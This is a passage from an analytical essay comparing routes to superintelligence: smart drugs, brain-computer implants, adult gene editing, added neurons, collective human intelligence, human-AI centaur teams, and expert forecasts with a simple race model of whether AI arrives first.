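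Repeated selection would probably meet similar resistance. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement and the value of genetic relatedness* that the word "eugenics" fits repeated selection better than it fits most of the things people call eugenics, because repeated selection means shaping the genetics of whole populations of embryos. A government that wanted many people seven standard deviations above the mean would have to overcome that objection, change the law, and persuade enough parents to raise the children.

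## Drugs, implants and added tissue in adult brains

Treating adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up. A working scientist already has an education, and researchers could find out within weeks or months whether a treatment had helped her, then adjust it and try again. But her brain has finished developing. It formed its long-distance connections when she was young and removed many that it didn't use. A treatment can stimulate her brain, edit its cells or attach something to it, but can't redo its development to a better design.

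### Smart drugs

Healthy people who want to think better mostly try three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no significant effect. The largest improvement on any kind of task was 0.43, for methylphenidate on tests of recall. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) separately analysed 19 trials and found an average effect of 0.10 for modafinil.

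If gains on these tests carried over to general ability, 0.21 SDs would equal about 3 IQ points. That is roughly the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos with an early genetic score, but the drug's effect is temporary. A rise of seven SDs would be more than 30 times the effect of methylphenidate, and these trials give no evidence that larger doses or combinations could produce it.

Modafinil's defenders think the tests hide some of its benefit. Reviewers of the research wrote in PsyPost (2015) that healthy people do very well on simple tests without any drug, which leaves little room for improvement. When the reviewers allowed for this, modafinil's benefits looked much stronger.

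Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used a task hard enough to avoid this problem in *Not so smart?*. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, and they found the best set only about half the time. Forty people tried the task on each of the three drugs and on a placebo, at least a week apart. On the drugs they generally worked longer and moved more items in and out, but each move gained them less, and their final knapsacks were slightly less valuable. People who worked more productively than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. That is discouraging for this route, because anyone trying to create a superhuman thinker would want to start with the most able people.

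An exam is closer to how students use these drugs. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students four short texts to study and tested them the next day. Taking methylphenidate before studying or before the exam made no significant difference. With about 25 students in each group, the trial would probably have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't contradict the small average gain Roberts and colleagues found.

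*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of several kinds of enhancement, concludes that drugs work no better than exercise, sleep or computer training. Algernon's law may explain this, since these drugs mainly change the levels of a few chemicals that the brain already makes, and evolution could easily have adjusted those levels.

### How an implant reads and writes

A brain-computer interface records brain activity through electrodes. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly, and an electrode close enough can detect the change. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, places its electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first operation, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull from Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying the electrodes into his brain.

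A program called a decoder then interprets the signals. The user tries to move a hand towards a target on a screen, and the decoder learns which patterns of firing go with which direction. It can then move a cursor whenever the patterns recur. Typing works in a similar way. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports a trial in which two participants tried to move their fingers as if using a keyboard, and an AI model predicted the letters. The faster one typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong.

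An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants do this in the nerve from the ear and have given many deaf people useful hearing. But an electrode tends to excite all the neurons around it, even if they do different jobs, so it is much easier to produce a sound or a flash of light than a particular thought. Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, is designed to read signals from the brain.

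Arbaugh's implant had 1,024 electrodes, but some of its threads pulled back from his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk as putting the implant's functionality at 10–15%. In the second patient, about 400 electrodes, or 39%, worked. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that after Neuralink made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

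The signals also drift, so users have to keep recalibrating the decoder. In October 2026 Neuralink said it had used more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants to train a model that is less affected by drift. For some users, calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, according to the company's post, which ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces.

### Restoring function and exceeding it

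Trials so far have tried to restore lost abilities, and some have done this very well. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He used his implant at home for two years without researchers present, spoke through it with 99% accuracy and worked full time.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the company's first pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental. Contrary Research says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement later, once it has shown that the technology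 is safe.

A cursor-control record that Neuralink announced in October already looks like enhancement. The record was 11.32 bits per second, where choosing one square from a grid of 1,024 conveys about 10 bits. Neuralink says that an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, and that the record is better than most able-bodied people achieve. ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison.

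Even if the comparison is right, the implant gives the participant a faster way to carry out decisions without improving the participant's thinking. Arbaugh can move a chess piece by thinking about it, but he still has to work out the move himself. The record is also well below the 39 to 60 bits per second of ordinary human communication.

Devices can probably carry much more. Paradromics, a competitor whose stated aim is to "restore and enhance" human abilities, claims in *Clinical Study* that its implant exceeded 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. That benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, but a patient would have to form 200 bits' worth of intentions every second to use it all. Paradromics (2026) has also reported more than four years of stable recordings from two sheep. Durability matters a great deal to a healthy buyer, who wouldn't want brain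 surgery every few years.

### Bostrom's case against implants

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that implants were unlikely to lead to superintelligence. His first reason was that the surgery can cause bleeding and infection. A paralysed person may gain enough to justify that risk, but a healthy person has much more to lose and can get most of the same benefits from an ordinary computer. The implant company Synchron reduces the risk by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel, but this puts them further from the neurons. Paradromics, a competitor, claims that its device is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's.

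Bostrom's second reason was that our eyes are already an excellent way to get data into the brain. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is specialised for interpreting them. The figures below come from different kinds of test, so small differences between them mean little.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Earlier implants, three participants in 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
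| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Neuralink's record, 2026 | 11.32 |
| Human communication, such as speech | 39 to 60 |
| Paradromics' device on its own benchmark | More than 200 |
| Human retina | About 10 million |

Bostrom argues that the bottleneck is making sense of the data. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in a few tens of bits of language per second, a tiny fraction of what the eye can deliver. If her eyes were the limit, she could read a physics textbook as fast as she could turn the pages. Sending the textbook through a brain implant wouldn't help her understand it any faster.

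I think this argument is very strong against implants that only bring in more information. It is weaker against implants that speed up output, since people can often think of a sentence faster than they can type it. But the time spent thinking limits that gain. If an engineer spends 50 minutes of each hour thinking and 10 typing, an implant that made typing instantaneous would make her only 1.2 times as fast.

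Bostrom's point about the eyes also doesn't apply to connections between parts of the brain. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen proposes putting millions of electrodes into several areas of one brain and wiring the areas together. He notes that white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Humans evidently evolved these connections even though they use a lot of resources, so adding more might make people more intelligent. The new links wouldn't need to be programmed, because the neurons at each end could learn to use them.

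He guesses that this would take more than a million connections to have a major effect, while today's implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would cause serious injury at that scale. And an electrode can't reproduce all the signals that pass back and forth across a real synapse, some of which may be important for learning.

Connecting two people's brains might need a hundredth as many links. Bostrom doubted that this would let people exchange complex thoughts, because each brain develops its own way of representing them. The brain's two halves work together through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, but they developed with those connections in place. Two adults would have to learn each other's signals, and Benson-Tilsen himself isn't sure that they would solve hard problems much better than two people talking.

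### Merging with AI

Musk hopes that implants will let people keep up with AI by joining it. Vance reports that Silicon Valley calls this "the Merge", the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would exceed the record for data rates by orders of magnitude "in the years to come". The best rate for controlling a cursor has roughly tripled since 2017, from 3.7 bits per second to 11.32.

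An early version of the merger exists. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a participant in Neuralink's speech trial who uses his implant to tell Grok, an AI agent, to carry out tasks on his computer. Neuralink has tested this prototype with one person and hasn't published detailed data on its speed or accuracy. It could be very valuable for someone who can't speak or move their hands.

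The man decides what he wants and Grok works out how to do it. Grok would do the same work if somebody typed the instruction, so the implant replaces a keyboard. If a later version of Grok became superintelligent, the man could consult it quickly, as could anyone with a phone, but his connection to it would not make it more intelligent.

In a real merger, the implant would have to take part in the thinking itself. It might pick up a mathematician's half-formed idea midway through a proof, develop it and return the result as a thought of her own. Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that nobody knows what the implant's program should compute. Programmers don't understand the signals that make up an abstract idea, so they can't write code that transforms them usefully.

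AI could perhaps learn this without anyone understanding it, but the training data would be hard to get. Decoders already learn to turn firing patterns into cursor movements, but they learn from examples in which researchers know the target because they put it on the screen. Nobody can label a half-formed mathematical idea in the same way, and the mathematician may not be able to say what it was. Developers might instead reward the implant whenever she solved a problem faster, but that would give them perhaps a few signals a day, while a model learning to repair software can get thousands of test results in an hour.

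Even a mathematician whose brain was deeply merged with an AI would outperform the AI alone only while the mathematician supplied something the AI lacked, such as good judgement about which problems matter. To justify the surgery, the merger would also have to outperform the same mathematician using the same AI through a screen.

### Editing the genes of adults

Changing the genes in an adult's brain could in principle raise intelligence much more than a drug could. It would mean writing the variants that genetic studies link to higher IQ into a living person's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is around two or three SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This is a guess, but in theory such a gain could take someone already four SDs above the mean to six or seven.

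He expects the effect to be far smaller than in an embryo for several reasons. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing and are no longer active in an adult. The periods when children learn certain things most easily have passed, and some damage has already built up. Many cells would never receive the edits.

Gene editors are hard to deliver to the brain because it has about 86 billion neurons, and a barrier around its blood vessels keeps out most large molecules. Researchers usually deliver the editors in harmless viruses or tiny particles of fat. They have edited genes in patients' livers and in the brains of mice, but the aim was to treat diseases that typically involve a single gene. Raising intelligence would take hundreds of edits in each of billions of cells.

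Mistakes are also much harder to deal with in an adult brain than in an embryo. Suppose a treatment makes 250 edits, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming any given cell. About 22% of the edited cells would be damaged. A laboratory working with stem cells could test them, discard the damaged ones and grow an embryo from a good one. If the treatment reached every neuron in an adult's brain, it would damage about 19 billion neurons, which no one could remove.

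A related proposal is to find the chemical signals that make a child's brain so good at learning and give them to adults. Benson-Tilsen says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense. It would at least address the problem that an adult's brain has already developed. But connections that the brain removed in childhood might not grow back, and making the remaining ones easier to change could damage what the person already knows.

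### Adding neurons

Surgeons could also give the brain more cells. Benson-Tilsen describes how more than 100 million neurons could be grown in a laboratory and transplanted into a person's brain. Researchers have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage. Some evidence also suggests that organoids, small lumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish, can connect with a mouse's brain.

Adding a hundred million neurons to a human brain would increase its neuron count by only about 0.1%. A 10% increase would take 8.6 billion, and an adult skull has little spare room. Nobody yet knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality, and their arrangement may matter as much as their number. If human problem-solving is limited by long-distance connections, as the proposal for wiring brain areas together assumes, extra neurons might improve it very little.

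Keeping the new tissue outside the body would avoid the skull's size limit. Electrodes would connect a person's brain to neurons in a tank, and engineers could keep adding neurons. The best-known step in this direction is DishBrain, a layer of several hundred thousand living neurons on a chip. In a simple version of the video game Pong, electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons, whose activity moved the paddle, and their play improved with practice. This shows that neurons in a dish can adapt to feedback, but Pong is far simpler than mathematics.

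Larger tissue needs a blood supply, because cells in the middle of a solid lump soon run out of oxygen. It would also need something like the structure a brain acquires through years of development and experience. Attaching it to a person would again raise the problem of making a million safe connections.

If engineers solved that problem, they would have to choose whether to attach living tissue or a chip. The chip would be faster and easier to copy. But neurons can adjust to one another without a programmer, so tissue might be useful before anyone knew what a chip should do with the brain's signals.

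## Groups, networks and teams of people with AI

People can combine their thinking without surgery by talking, writing and sharing computers. Groups that do this already achieve things no single person could, such as designing an airliner. The collective route to superintelligence depends on how much further such groups can improve.

### How a group outdoes its members

When a group divides its work, each member has to understand only part of it. The engineers who design an airliner's wing don't need to know how its fuel pumps work, as long as both teams keep to an agreed specification.

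Pooling information can make a group more accurate than anyone in it. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. And if everyone has read the same misleading article, their mistakes aren't independent and extra voters add little.

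Groups can also correct errors. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of the errors in a paper, only 2.7% of the errors get past all three.

Some problems can't be split among many people. If every step of a proof depends on the one before, a hundred mathematicians can't work on separate steps at the same time. Nobody can think of an idea that connects two facts without knowing both. Coordination also gets harder as a group grows, because ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, while a thousand form almost half a million. Managers reduce the number of conversations by summarising, but every summary omits some information.

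In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. He won after four months and said he had never put as much effort into any other game. According to The Week in Chess (2025), a handful of young experts, helped by chess programs, did most of the analysis that made the game close. At a key moment the voters didn't follow the experts' best advice, and the group played a worse move than one it had already found. A better way of combining opinions might have helped the group more than another 50,000 voters.

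### Are science and markets already superintelligent?

Markets pool information on a huge scale. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that if a source of tin fails, the price rises and people everywhere use less tin, though few know why. No planner could gather all the knowledge behind that price. But a market can't prove a theorem or comfort a patient, so it fails any test that requires excellence across many fields.

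The scientific community covers far more subjects, but it can't pass Bostrom's test of vastly outperforming current systems, because it is itself a current system. The result depends on the date of the comparison. Someone in 1600 who could see today's scientific community would probably have called it superintelligent at astronomy, medicine and engineering, though perhaps not at poetry or diplomacy.

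That comparison shows that groups can improve enormously even though the brains in them stay much the same. But the improvement took four centuries, during which the world's population grew about fifteenfold and people invented most of the instruments that science now uses. Because the population can't grow that much in a few decades, a similar leap in that time would have to come mainly from better institutions and tools, and the most powerful new tool is AI.

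### Vinge's case for amplifying people

Vinge argued in 1993 that "intelligence amplification" was a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. In humans, he wrote, "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

He starts from the premise that people already have general intelligence, so an engineer who improves them doesn't have to create it. That is true, and it explains why amplification progressed quickly at first. Spreadsheets and search engines helped millions of people long before any program could write a decent essay.

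Vinge also assumed that AI developers would first have to work out what human minds are and then build machines with all the same abilities. But developers now train models to do things that nobody can fully explain, so they have avoided much of the work that was supposed to make AI the harder route.

The argument also assumes, though Vinge didn't say so, that better tools will keep making people more capable without the human brain becoming the bottleneck. A search engine can find a thousand relevant papers in a second, but a scientist still needs months to read them. An AI that reads them for her removes the bottleneck by doing part of her thinking.

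Vinge proposed several projects, including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software to help groups think together, and treating the whole internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of these and might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else did. It has since connected billions of people, but its largest contribution to superintelligence may be the text they wrote, which developers used to train AI. Vinge expected work on amplifying human intelligence and work on AI to help each other.

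Vinge drew an analogy from biology that works against his own argument. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an addition to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If so, the addition eventually managed without the crystals, which correspond to people in Vinge's analogy.

### Heylighen's global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, thinks that superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a "global brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology. *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his commentary on Chalmers, argues that intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction with the world through senses and actions, which a program shut inside a computer lacks however fast it runs.

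This argument has some merit. A chemist learns from smells, spills and failed reactions that never appear in a published paper, and billions of people notice things every day that no laboratory records. LeCun similarly complains that text contains too little about the physical world.

But AI can interact with the world too. AI agents already operate computers and launch experiments, and engineers can connect them to cameras, robots, laboratory instruments and one another. Copies of a model can also share what they learn much faster than people can. Chalmers's own route to human-level AI allowed for simulating a brain's body and surroundings. Heylighen's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a superintelligence to be well connected, but it doesn't show that the connections have to include people.

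A more modest version of his view, which is harder to answer, is that a network that includes people might become superhuman sooner than a network of machines alone. Billions of people already have eyes, hands, bank accounts and the trust of their neighbours, and there are no robots in place that could replace them. But if the people only carried out measurements and repairs, the superintelligence would still be a machine.

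### The rise and fall of the chess centaur

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as a team. Players call such a team a centaur. Kasparov played in the first centaur event in 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. He explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he wanted "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

A "freestyle" chess tournament in 2005 let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were better at directing their programs to examine the right positions in depth. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of humans and computers, called centaurs, consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, even though the programs were already stronger than any human.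 One of the winning entries relied on the supercomputer Hydra, so its human members may have contributed little.

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated chess teams to find out how a weaker partner can help a stronger one. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, which had learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between their suggestions. Playing alone against the same opponent, Maia scored 40% of the available points and Leela 35%.

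| Manager choosing between Maia and Leela | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Random choice | Between 35% and 40% |
| A strong chess program | 48–50% |
| A program trained only to tell which partner does better in which positions | 54% |
| A near-ideal manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

The strong chess program could have scored 94% by playing the game itself, but it was a worse manager than the program that had learned its partners' strengths. This may explain how amateurs beat grandmasters in 2005.

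Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. When the gap in strength between the partners was fairly small, the team still did slightly better than Leela alone. When it was larger, neither realistic manager could beat Leela alone. The near-ideal manager could, so the weaker partner still suggested some valuable moves that the realistic managers couldn't identify. Maia chooses its moves without looking ahead, so a person with time to think might contribute more.

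Real human-computer chess teams, known as centaurs, also lost their lead. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, a program playing alone finished first and the best centaur came third.

In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, wins have almost disappeared. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he describes beating an opponent a few years earlier by preparing a move whose strength the programs of the time couldn't detect. After programs based on neural networks arrived, he spent 37 moves of one championship game manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn, and still drew. Apart from a clerical slip and one player's apparent forfeits, only one of the final's 120 games had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence*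 (2022). Ten players shared the next title, in 2025.

These draws are weaker evidence against centaurs than they look. Good play by both sides may lead to a draw, in which case no partner could improve the result. Each side was also a human paired with a computer, so the games don't compare a centaur with a computer alone. The 2017 tournament did make that comparison, but one event is a small sample.

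### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Researchers call it "augmentation" when a person and an AI working together outperform the person alone, and "synergy" when they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. A team can achieve augmentation and still do worse than the AI alone, so keeping the person on the team improves performance only when there is synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Teams did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

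In one set of experiments with the same design, teams of people and AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate than either alone on another. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. It was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

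Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This gap looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Teams that divided the work between person and AI tended to do better than those that didn't, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

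AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the models studied were probably weaker than today's best.

Both analyses leave out cases that could favour the collective route. They cover only tasks that people can attempt alone, and the comparison with AI requires tasks that AI can attempt alone too. A team might do something that neither could begin without the other, and a superintelligent team that could do so would be especially interesting. Most experiments also study one person and one program for a short time, so they provide little evidence about what a research institute could do in ten years.

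### When a person helps and when a person gets in the way

A person can improve an AI's results if she fixes more of its mistakes than she adds, even if she is worse than the AI overall. For example, if she corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers, she improves the results whenever the AI is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

| AI alone is right | Errors she fixes per 1,000 cases | Correct answers she spoils | Team is right |
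|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9 | 94.1% |
| 98% | 10 | 9.8 | 98.0% |
| 99% | 5 | 9.9 | 98.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 10 | 99.0% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She helps until the AI is right about 98% of the time, and after that she does more harm than good because so few errors are left to fix. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes human intervention at this stage as an "asymmetric error channel". In practice, the last errors are probably also the hardest to spot. She could do less damage by overruling the AI only when she was almost certain, but then she would rarely contribute.

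People help most when they have information the AI lacks, when they can tell where it is weak, or when they take a separate part of the job that they do better. They tend to make the team's results worse when they have the final say over decisions that the AI makes better. They may still be right to keep the final say for safety or legal reasons.

### Where the human share goes

When AI takes over part of a task, people can still contribute through different skills. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* cites a study of chess tournaments by Krakowski and colleagues (2023), who found that once strong programs took part, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the programs mattered more. AI research may now be at a similar stage, since agents do much of the routine work while people still supply most of the core ideas.

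That leaves people with a role only until AI can do the new job better too. A computer can also learn from results how to configure a chess program, as the best trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation did. If AI takes over each job in turn, the team will eventually be just as capable without its human members. By then the collective route will have led to a machine superintelligence, even if people still own it and set its goals.

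Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes Kasparov as calling the period when people and machines compete at chess "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". The period in which a person working with a machine beats a machine alone may be just as short in other fields. Its length depends partly on whether AI can learn the work from clear results, which chess provides after every game and diplomacy does not.

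People can also learn from the machines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2025) taught four elite grandmasters ideas extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. The grandmasters then did better on test positions. This makes people stronger when they play alone, but because the ideas came from AlphaZero, it doesn't follow that the grandmasters could improve its play.

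### How to detect a lasting human contribution

The most direct test would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same difficult tasks, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of AI. If the team's lead over AI alone held steady across generations, that would be good evidence that people contribute something lasting, but if it kept shrinking, their contribution would probably be temporary.

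Researchers should also test the team with a second AI in place of the person, since two different models may catch each other's mistakes. If the second AI improved the result as much as the person did, the team would need a second opinion, but it wouldn't have to come from a human. The comparison should also account for cost. If a team takes a week, the AI it is compared with should be allowed extra computing worth a week's wages.

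The tasks would have to be ones in which the person does some of the thinking and doesn't just supply requests, permission or data.

Such comparisons are still rare, even in chess. Of the 84 groups of recent studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, only seven examined whether people and AI work better together, and none of the seven involved a language model. Starting with chess would be inexpensive. Organisers could give leading correspondence players and an unaided program the same hardware and the same number of days per move, and begin each game from an unbalanced position to make draws less likely.

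## Which route is likely to come first

Few people have compared all the routes, and their comparisons rest mostly on judgement. Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible of his five paths, but he wrote in *The Conversation* that he had no strong opinion about how long it would take. According to the summary of his book in *SRG 4*, he expected brain emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough gradual progress in existing technologies, but he found the path to AI less clear and thought progress along it might be discontinuous.

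In 2014, supporters of emulation and genetics could at least list the steps that remained, while AI developers could not. But a route with a clear list of steps can still be slow, and AI developers have since made rapid progress without a complete list.

Benson-Tilsen rates ways of amplifying human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He calls the result a "table of made-up numbers", so its figures are evidence only of his opinion. His reasoning is more useful. Emulation researchers have to get a whole mind running before they can improve it, whereas geneticists start from a normal human brain and can learn from billions of living people which variants are associated with high ability. He concludes that engineering embryos is "the way that will work". But he compares these methods only with each other, not with AI, which he hopes to delay.

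### What AI researchers expected in 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, run in 2012 and 2013, about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. They were asked which research approaches on a list might contribute most to such machines, and could choose several.

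Overall, 29% chose whole brain emulation. The share was 46% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) and 0% among the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

Only 29 of those 100 researchers replied. Even a random sample of that size would have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing no votes for emulation if 10% of the whole group favoured it. Bostrom had co-written the emulation roadmap and helped to host the AGI conferences, which may have attracted people who shared his interest. A vote for emulation wasn't a prediction that it would come first, since a respondent might have expected brain scans to help AI developers. The list didn't include genetic enhancement.

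The respondents weren't especially good at identifying the approach that has since made the most progress. Cognitive science came first with 48%, ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), which today's leading models depend on. This is a reason to be careful with any expert ranking of the routes, including the experts' low opinion of emulation.

### Forecasts with different targets

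More recent forecasts give dates, but for different achievements. In July 2026, the typical forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a stricter target.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a more demanding definition of AGI, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

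In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project instead forecast a rate, expecting METR's time horizon to double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or roughly two and a half years. Naam's estimates for real work are over 30 times shorter, so starting from those would add nearly two years. Both timelines assume that the trend will continue and that a long horizon is enough, and METR's measurements can't guarantee either.

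Schons suggests that a human brain could first be emulated in the late 2040s. He calls this date optimistic, says it depends on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, and adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cited a more hopeful estimate from the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 48% chance by 2039. Another reader replied that such markets are weak evidence beyond a year, because bettors have strong incentives to choose questions that settle sooner.

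| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | A machine does most professions as well as a typical person | Even odds by 2040 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
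| Schons | A convincing emulation of a generic human brain | Late 2040s, if all goes well |
| Manifold | Human brain emulation | 48% by 2039 |

None of these is a forecast of superintelligence, but Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of reaching the typical human level. The median answers were 10% and 75%, while the most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. A generic emulation would start at about human level, so it would have a similar gap to close before becoming superintelligent.

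### A simple race

Whether another route beats AI to superintelligence depends on how long that route takes and how likely AI is to succeed each year. Genetic enhancement would take about 30 years if researchers needed ten to perfect a method and the children needed twenty to grow up. Suppose AI has the same chance of reaching superintelligence every year. Genetic enhancement would then come first only if AI failed in all 30 years. If AI's chance is 5% a year, the probability of that is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 10% a year, it is 0.90³⁰, or about 4%.

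If governments halted work on AI for ten years while work on the rival route continued, AI would have only 20 years to come first. The rival route's chance of coming first would rise to about 36% or 12%.

| Years the rival needs | AI at 5% a year | With a ten-year halt | AI at 10% a year | With a ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 12% | 35% |
| 30 | 21% | 36% | 4% | 12% |
| 40 | 13% | 21% | 1.5% | 4% |
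| 50 | 8% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The forecasts for AGI imply yearly chances above and below these. Metaculus's 2032 date implies about 11% a year, which would give a rival route that takes 30 years a 3% chance of arriving first. The institute's experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), or about 2% a year, which would make the rival slightly more likely than not to arrive first. The experts' median therefore doesn't justify confidence that AI will come first.

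The calculation has some serious faults. The chance of success probably won't stay constant, because nobody knows whether today's methods are good enough. Suppose there is an even chance that they are, and that AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year if they are and a 1% chance if they aren't. AI's chance in the first year is then 10.5%, almost the same as in the 10% column, but the 30-year rival comes first 37% of the time instead of 4%. The rival comes first almost only when today's methods aren't good enough, because otherwise AI almost certainly arrives within 30 years.

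The table also assumes that the rival is certain to succeed on schedule. If genetic enhancement had only a one-in-three chance of ever producing a superintelligence, its 21% would fall to 7%. Even 7% may be too high if superintelligence means Chalmers's AI++.

The table also simplifies the effects of a halt. Chips could pile up or improve during the halt, and researchers could keep publishing ideas, so AI's chance might be higher afterwards. A strict ban on large computing projects would also stop emulation.

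### Money and people

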